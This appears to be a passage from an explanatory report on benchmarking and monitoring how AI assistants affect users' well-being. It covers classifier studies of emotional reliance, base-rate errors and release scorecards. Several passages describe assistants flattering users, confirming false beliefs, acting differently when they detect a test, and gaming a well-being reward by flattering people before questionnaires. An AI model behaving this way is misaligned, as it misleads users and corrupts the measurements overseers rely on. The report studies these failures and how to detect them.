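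The addition has a visible effect on the scores. The benchmark combines three components for each dimension with a geometric mean, which penalises a single low score more than an ordinary average does. OpenAI's o3 scored 74 on factual questions about religion, 43 on open questions about faith, and 25 on faith where it was relevant to other questions:

$$\sqrt[3]{74 \times 43 \times 25} \approx 43$$

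A further geometric mean over the seven dimensions gives o3 its overall score of 72. Without the faith dimension, o3 would score about 78. The top three models would keep their order, so in this case including faith affects the scores more than which model ranks first.

The Christian version of the benchmark uses judges that act as Christian experts and look for biblical grounding and theological coherence, according to *Flourishing AI Initiative* from Gloo, the technology company that led the original project. In June 2026, none of 36 models scored above 78, and the average for faith was 50. Gloo attributes the low scores to secular or neutral answers that avoid explicit Christian claims.

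This could be a sensible test for a church choosing an assistant for its members, and its name makes the standard clear. But if a Muslim or an atheist asks how to cope with a death in the family, an intrusive answer could score higher than one that respects their beliefs. A low score on this version shows that an assistant doesn't give Christian guidance, but it doesn't show that the assistant fails to support human flourishing.

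Secular benchmarks make such choices too. Under EUDAIMONIA's code, an assistant should discourage emotional closeness to it by default, although an informed adult can ask for role play. Some of ImpactBench's outside experts questioned whether a feeling of intimacy with an AI is always harmful. An evaluator should state the standard next to the score and ask whether the assistant's users would accept that standard.

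### Whether better scores predict better outcomes

None of these benchmarks has shown that people who use a higher-scoring assistant end up better off. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that passing a metric for supporting agency does not show that users become more autonomous. *EUDAIMONIA* measures behaviour that its researchers consider a precursor of harm, based on court cases, research on how people become attached to each other, and the views of psychologists. This evidence is a reason to take the behaviour seriously, but it doesn't show how much a better score would help.

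Trials have tested some of the behaviours that these benchmarks score. In the month-long steering experiments by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking assistants increased attachment without affecting emotional health, so a EUDAIMONIA score might predict effects on attachment but not on emotional health. For sycophancy, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues provide more direct support, since flattering replies left people less willing to repair a relationship than critical replies did. Neither team tested whether benchmark scores predict how ordinary products affect users.

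The Oxford trial of medical advice is a reason for caution about these benchmarks, because the models' good test scores did not lead to better decisions by users. Well-being benchmarks at least examine advice and conversation, but their simulated users may not reproduce what makes real interactions fail. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine how much this affected their results.

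A convincing study would need many assistants, because comparing two gives only one difference in scores and one difference in outcomes. With ten assistants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The study could work like this:

1. Choose 30 assistants with a wide range of scores, including several versions of the same model, and fix the benchmark and its weights in advance.
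2. Randomly assign 12,000 people, 400 to each assistant, for eight weeks. Measure loneliness, emotional dependence and unaided decision-making before and after.
3. With consent, score a sample of the real conversations against the same metrics.
4. Test whether the benchmark score predicts the average outcome for each assistant's users, and whether it does so better than user satisfaction or a general capability score.

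If a benchmark failed to predict users' outcomes, scoring their real conversations would show why. If the benchmark also failed to predict how assistants behaved in those conversations, the problem would lie in its scenarios or simulated users. If it predicted that behaviour correctly, the behaviour would matter less to users' outcomes than the benchmark's designers thought.

The study needs to be large because the effects are probably small. If the assistants' true effects on loneliness have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the usual scale, and people's first and last loneliness scores correlate at 0.7, the study would have about 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.6 between benchmark scores and effects. A smaller trial could vary one behaviour in one model and test whether it matters, but it would validate at most one metric.

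### The case for using benchmarks anyway

Waiting for such a study before using any benchmark would be a mistake. Even a rough automated test for sycophancy might have led OpenAI to delay its GPT-4o update, and the company could have rerun it after each correction.

Benchmarks are also easier to repeat than trials, because a month-long trial with 2,000 people can't be rerun with a different assistant on the same people as they were at the start. MIT Media Lab's technical documentation, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, explains how to run and modify the ImpactBench pipeline, so a sceptic can change the judge or the scenarios and see whether the ranking holds.

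The strongest reason to simulate users is safety. Researchers can't ethically give a suicidal teenager an untested assistant to find out whether it makes things worse. In the UK trial of personal advice, the filter that protected participants also limited what researchers could learn about an assistant without it. A simulated conversation can continue when it becomes dangerous because no real person is at risk.

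Failures in these tests can justify action even without evidence about average outcomes. If an assistant encourages a simulated 14-year-old to keep secrets from her parents, the developer has good reason to fix that behaviour at once. Passing is weaker evidence, because an assistant that avoids the behaviour in all six conversations could still show it in more than a third of similar ones, based on the interval calculated earlier.

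## Monitoring live use and setting targets

Benchmarks can't show how often an assistant fails in ordinary use, because their designers choose difficult cases. Developers have records of enormous numbers of ordinary conversations, but they are private and usually end before the user has acted on the advice. To learn from them, developers run automatic classifiers over the conversations and link survey answers to usage. They can also ask users later how things turned out.

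### OpenAI's affective-use study

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied emotional conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt with a question for a language model to answer, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. The other 20 check for more specific signs and run only if a related broad classifier gives a positive result, which reduces computation. The researchers stored the labels with an internal user identifier, but did not store the conversation text.

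The study covered more than 3 million conversations and about 36 million classifications. OpenAI's summary reports nearly 40 million interactions, which seems to refer to classifications. A reader who took these for conversations would overestimate the sample more than tenfold.

The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In a survey of 4,076 people, the two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. The groups differed more in the classifier results, with pet names more than twice as common in power users' conversations.

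Most of the emotional use came from a few people. Among about 6,000 mostly English-speaking power users, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations.

Linking the survey to the usage records also allowed a check on the classifiers. Among about 400 people with both kinds of data, those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection or sought support more often in their conversations. This is only modest evidence that the classifiers work, because the group was small and had chosen to answer. The survey also appeared only on the website, although the voice mode had started on phones.

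Phang and colleagues followed power users over time and found that signs of emotional use stayed level or declined for most but increased for a few. They couldn't tell whether the assistant or something else in those users' lives had caused the increase, so an experiment such as the MIT and OpenAI trial is also needed.

### OpenAI's measures of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common emotional reliance is by looking for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It found possible signs among about 0.15% of users in a given week and in 0.03% of messages. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people.

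OpenAI had also updated GPT-5 to respond better in these conversations, and it measured the improvement in three ways:

| Method | Compared with | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 97% of replies met the company's standard, up from 50% |
| Estimate from live conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies fell short of the standard |
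| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

In the automated test, the share of failures fell from 50% to 3%. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, partly because they compared the new version with a different model. But OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and track its performance, so a high automated score partly shows that the model had learned the guides. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, so a score of 97% suggests more certainty about what counts as a good reply than the experts had.

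All three methods measure the model's replies, not whether users became less dependent.

### Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for three risks: that the assistant would distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions or actions that should reflect their own values. They called these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user.

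A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised the behaviour it found. Software grouped similar summaries so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual conversations.

More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. The first step also missed slightly more than one in ten of the conversations the researchers wanted to find.

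Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for the other two risks was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Because software made up around 40% of use, an overall average is a poor measure of the risk in personal advice.

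The assistant seldom invented facts outright. More often, users looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and the assistant gave it. These beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. Hanna's assistant guessed at this when it treated the cancelled holiday as part of a pattern.

Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Some users had sent a message the assistant drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me". This method would miss Hanna unless she went back to the same conversation to complain. It could also count people who had no such regret, since even a few classifier errors matter when the true rate is this low.

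Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users seemed to have made judgments or taken actions that conflicted with their values, probably because many of those users already regretted them.

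This pattern fits the idea that immediate ratings reflect the benefit people expect. It doesn't show that disempowering replies caused the higher ratings. People who look for agreement may also be more generous raters, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but the mix of people who left ratings may have changed too.

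The researchers then tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would discourage such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Training on this preference model might not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it.

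### Why most flags for a rare problem are wrong

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations shows emotional dependence, and that a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would give these results:

| | Dependence present | Dependence absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

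The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%$$

The classifier rarely mislabels a conversation, but 999 conversations are unaffected for every one that is affected, so false alarms outnumber real cases eleven to one.

A developer who reported the share of flagged conversations would put dependence at 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. If the error rates are known, the developer can correct for them:

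$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{share of cases caught} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.01089 - 0.01}{0.9 - 0.01} = 0.001$$

But the correction is very sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the developer assumed a rate of 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall by more than half, and at 1.1% it would be below zero.

A second classifier with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged conversations, would keep 810 real cases and about 100 false alarms if its errors were independent of the first one's. About 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But both classifiers may mislabel the same ambiguous conversations, so people should check a sample of the final flags, with users' consent. Missed cases are harder to find because they make up only about 1 in 9,900 unflagged conversations. Someone who checked 1,000 of these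 conversations at random would probably find none. The developer can instead mix known cases into the data and count how many the classifier catches.

Counting users makes the problem worse. Someone with 20 conversations a week has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 5% for someone with five. Heavy users would therefore look more dependent even if they were not.

Classifier errors also make it harder to compare two versions of an assistant. If the new version raised the rate of dependence from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 conversations, detecting the increase with 80% power would require about 78,000 conversations with each version using a perfect classifier, and about 870,000 using the classifier in the example.

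The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a user is flagged. When only 8% of flags are correct, the assistant could reasonably mention friends or suggest a break, but the company should not label the user as dependent or restrict their account.

### Asking users later

Follow-up questions can reveal outcomes that a transcript doesn't show, such as regret or a repaired friendship. Anderson and colleagues would ask these questions only of users who have opted in.

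The developer should choose conversations for follow-up at random, because choosing those that users rated or returned to would leave out many of the people for whom the advice worked out badly. Even with a random sample, missing answers can bias the results. Suppose 10% of users regret following the advice, but only 10% of them answer, compared with 20% of everyone else. The measured rate of regret would be about 5%, half the true rate. As with dropout from a trial, uneven response rates can also make a new version look better than it is, so the developer should report how many people answered for each version and pay some of those who didn't answer at first to respond.

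### Measures in recent system cards

In October 2025, OpenAI decided to add emotional reliance to its standard tests before each release. Its system cards, which report a model's tests and known risks, now include two kinds of evidence about emotional reliance. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 card that measurements from live use show how common a risk is and whether users' behaviour is changing. Tests before release cover something closer to the worst case, often with long conversations in which an earlier model has already responded badly.

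OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a newer test in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and tries to get the model to make a mistake. The test scores every reply, which avoids a weakness Li and colleagues see in tests that score only the final answer.

| Share of replies within policy | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
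| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of replies that broke the self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Of the three declines, only this one was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, reporting that undesirable replies had not increased in its experiments with live users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the results differed.

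Both results could be correct, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But bad replies about self-harm are rare in ordinary use, so finding no increase is reassuring only if the live experiment was very large. The conversations of the people most at risk may also be more like the simulated ones than like the average chat.

More recent models have done better on some of these measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. The card also sets a rule, for users of all ages, that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. The October cards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and for GPT-6.1 Terra list the simulated-user tests and a separate benchmark, MentalHealthBench.

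### Indicators, thresholds and rewards

A developer can use the same measure as a monitored indicator, a release threshold or a training reward. Staff use an indicator to decide when to investigate, and a threshold to block the release of a model that scores too low. Using the measure as a reward changes the model directly. OpenAI used its self-harm test as an indicator for GPT-5.6 Sol, since the decline on that test led to further monitoring but did not stop the release.

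An indicator can improve without any change in what it is supposed to measure. If the assistant lectures users who write "I can't manage without you", they may learn to stop writing it but remain just as dependent. Staff can also make the trend look better by narrowing the indicator's definition. To guard against this, they should use the old and new definitions side by side for a while.

A team that has to meet a threshold may keep testing new versions until one passes. If versions that are slightly too weak each have a 20% chance of passing by luck, a team that tests five of them has a 67% chance that at least one will pass. The team might also train on conversations that closely resemble the test. Keeping some test cases secret and retesting the chosen version on new ones makes both strategies less useful.

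Using a measure as a training reward creates the most pressure, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score. An assistant rewarded for low dependence could become cold, which would drive away attached users and keep others from becoming attached. In the steering trials by Kirk and colleagues, colder assistants produced less attachment, but users' health was no better. An assistant rewarded for reported well-being could flatter people shortly before they answer the questionnaire, or persuade them that their lives are going well.

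Each reward therefore needs a second measure that would get worse if the assistant gamed the reward. Dependence can be paired with whether people got the help they came for, and reported well-being with actions and relationships that the assistant can't improve by praising the user. At least one measure of each important outcome should stay out of training, so that the developer has an independent way to discover that the reward has stopped working.

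### Training for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues accept these risks but still argue that developers should train for well-being in at least one widely accessible, optional mode, offered alongside the normal assistant. In this mode, the assistant would offer the roles of concierge, collaborator and coach. It would also look for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, and could slow down or point out the pattern before suggesting outside help.

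They describe three kinds of training signal, which differ mainly in cost:

- The cheapest scores single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to show that this behaviour leads to better outcomes.
- A more expensive option trains a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and uses changes in the prediction to reward individual replies.
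- The most expensive collects real outcomes and trains the assistant to prefer conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

The prediction model addresses the problem that one outcome may follow fifty replies. Anderson and colleagues suggest a method called potential-based shaping. If $\Phi$ is the predicted outcome before a reply and $\Phi'$ the prediction after it, the reply earns

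$$\text{reward} = \text{outcome, if known yet} + \Phi' - \Phi$$

Suppose the predicted chance that Hanna will be glad of the advice starts at 0.4. The assistant asks how her friend would describe the quarrel, which annoys her, and the prediction falls to 0.3. It then helps her write a calmer message, and the prediction rises to 0.7. The two replies score −0.1 and +0.4. A month later she is glad, which counts as 1, so the final step scores the remaining 0.3. The total is 0.6, which is the outcome minus the starting prediction. The predictions in between always cancel out, so they can't change which conversation is best.

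This protection disappears if the real outcome never arrives and the developer uses the prediction in its place. The assistant could then earn rewards by steering conversations in ways that raise the prediction. Shaping also can't correct a badly chosen outcome.

Liang and colleagues got good results in a simulated shop by training on feedback given after the consequences were known, but it is much easier to score how a purchase turns out than how a friendship does.

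### Paternalism, privacy, delay and profit

Training an assistant for well-being requires someone to decide what counts as well-being. Letting users choose the assistant's role and overrule it seems a good answer within a conversation, though Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. It is less convincing for delayed feedback, because a follow-up question such as "Are you still together?" rewards advice to stay in a bad relationship. This is another reason to record users' own goals beforehand.

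Someone who returns every night for reassurance may be the least likely to choose an assistant that challenges them. A developer can offer the mode to randomly selected users and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. User choice also does not protect other people, such as Hanna's friend. Anderson and colleagues want separate limits on harm to others, which would have to apply whatever role the user picks.

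The privacy objection is harder to answer. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little as possible, with consent, and point out that companies already train on signals such as engagement without checking their long-term effects. That is true, but asking whether someone left their husband collects new and sensitive information. Limiting the data also makes some harms harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations, partly to protect privacy, so they couldn't see harms that build up over months. For self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI now carries short safety summaries from one conversation to the next. Extending this to loneliness or marital trouble would require a much more intimate record and separate consent.

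Delayed feedback is also very noisy. Suppose one style of advice leads to better outcomes than another by 0.1 standard deviations. If one person gets the better advice and another the worse, the first will have the better outcome only about 53% of the time. Establishing which style is better would take about 2,500 such comparisons. By contrast, if 73% of raters prefer one of two answers on sight, about 35 judgments are usually enough to show it. Delayed outcomes are therefore more practical for testing a few styles of advice than for training on individual replies. The developer can also use them to find which immediate signs predict good outcomes, then train on those signs and repeat the check after each major update.

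The proposal is weakest on commercial incentives. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that companies gain from continued use even when users would be better off using the assistant less. They want providers to disclose what each mode is trained for and to publish how its behaviour changes between versions. Disclosure would help outsiders notice if a "well-being" mode was built to keep people subscribed, but it wouldn't make a company accept lower revenue. A stronger safeguard would be to let people outside the product team choose the outcome measures and stop a release.

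A cheaper alternative is to keep the same model and change only its instructions and interface. Anderson and colleagues expect that training a model for immediate approval would continue to undermine such changes. This is plausible, and it could be tested by comparing a model specially trained as a coach with an ordinary model instructed to act as one. If users did equally well with both after two months, the extra training would be hard to justify.

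Developers have good reason to offer and test such a mode, but not to use reported well-being as its main reward. They should first use delayed outcomes to decide which version to release.

### A sample scorecard

The scorecard below is for a hypothetical release. The developer has randomly assigned 1,600 people to use either the current assistant or a release candidate for four weeks, and has decided in advance which results would block the release.

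| Measure | Current | Candidate | Difference (95% interval) | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task success:** finished work that meets the standard | 78% | 82% | +4 points (1 to 7) | Interval includes a fall of 2 points |
| **Satisfaction:** average rating from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 (0.2 to 0.4) | None; a fall leads to an investigation |
| **Reliance:** planted errors that users resist after a right first answer | 62% | 51% | −11 points (−15 to −7) | Interval includes a fall of 5 points or more |
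| **Emotional dependence:** users whose score rises beyond the reliable-change threshold | 5.0% | 5.5% | +0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.7) | Interval includes a rise of 3 points |
| **Well-being:** loneliness at week 4, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.02 | +0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) | Interval includes a rise of 0.1 |

The reliance result blocks this release because people accept many more of the candidate's serious mistakes. An overall score could have hidden this problem, since the candidate also produces better work and people like it more.

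The limit for dependence is looser than it should be. A rise of 3 percentage points would affect 30 more people in every thousand, but a trial of this size can't reliably rule out increases much smaller than that. The developer should therefore release a new version gradually and keep monitoring live conversations for signs of dependence.

The developer should next find out why users resist fewer errors, for example by checking whether the candidate sounds more confident when it is wrong. The corrected version then has to pass the test with new planted errors. If managers want to release the candidate despite a blocking result, they should give their reasons in the system card, next to the failed score.
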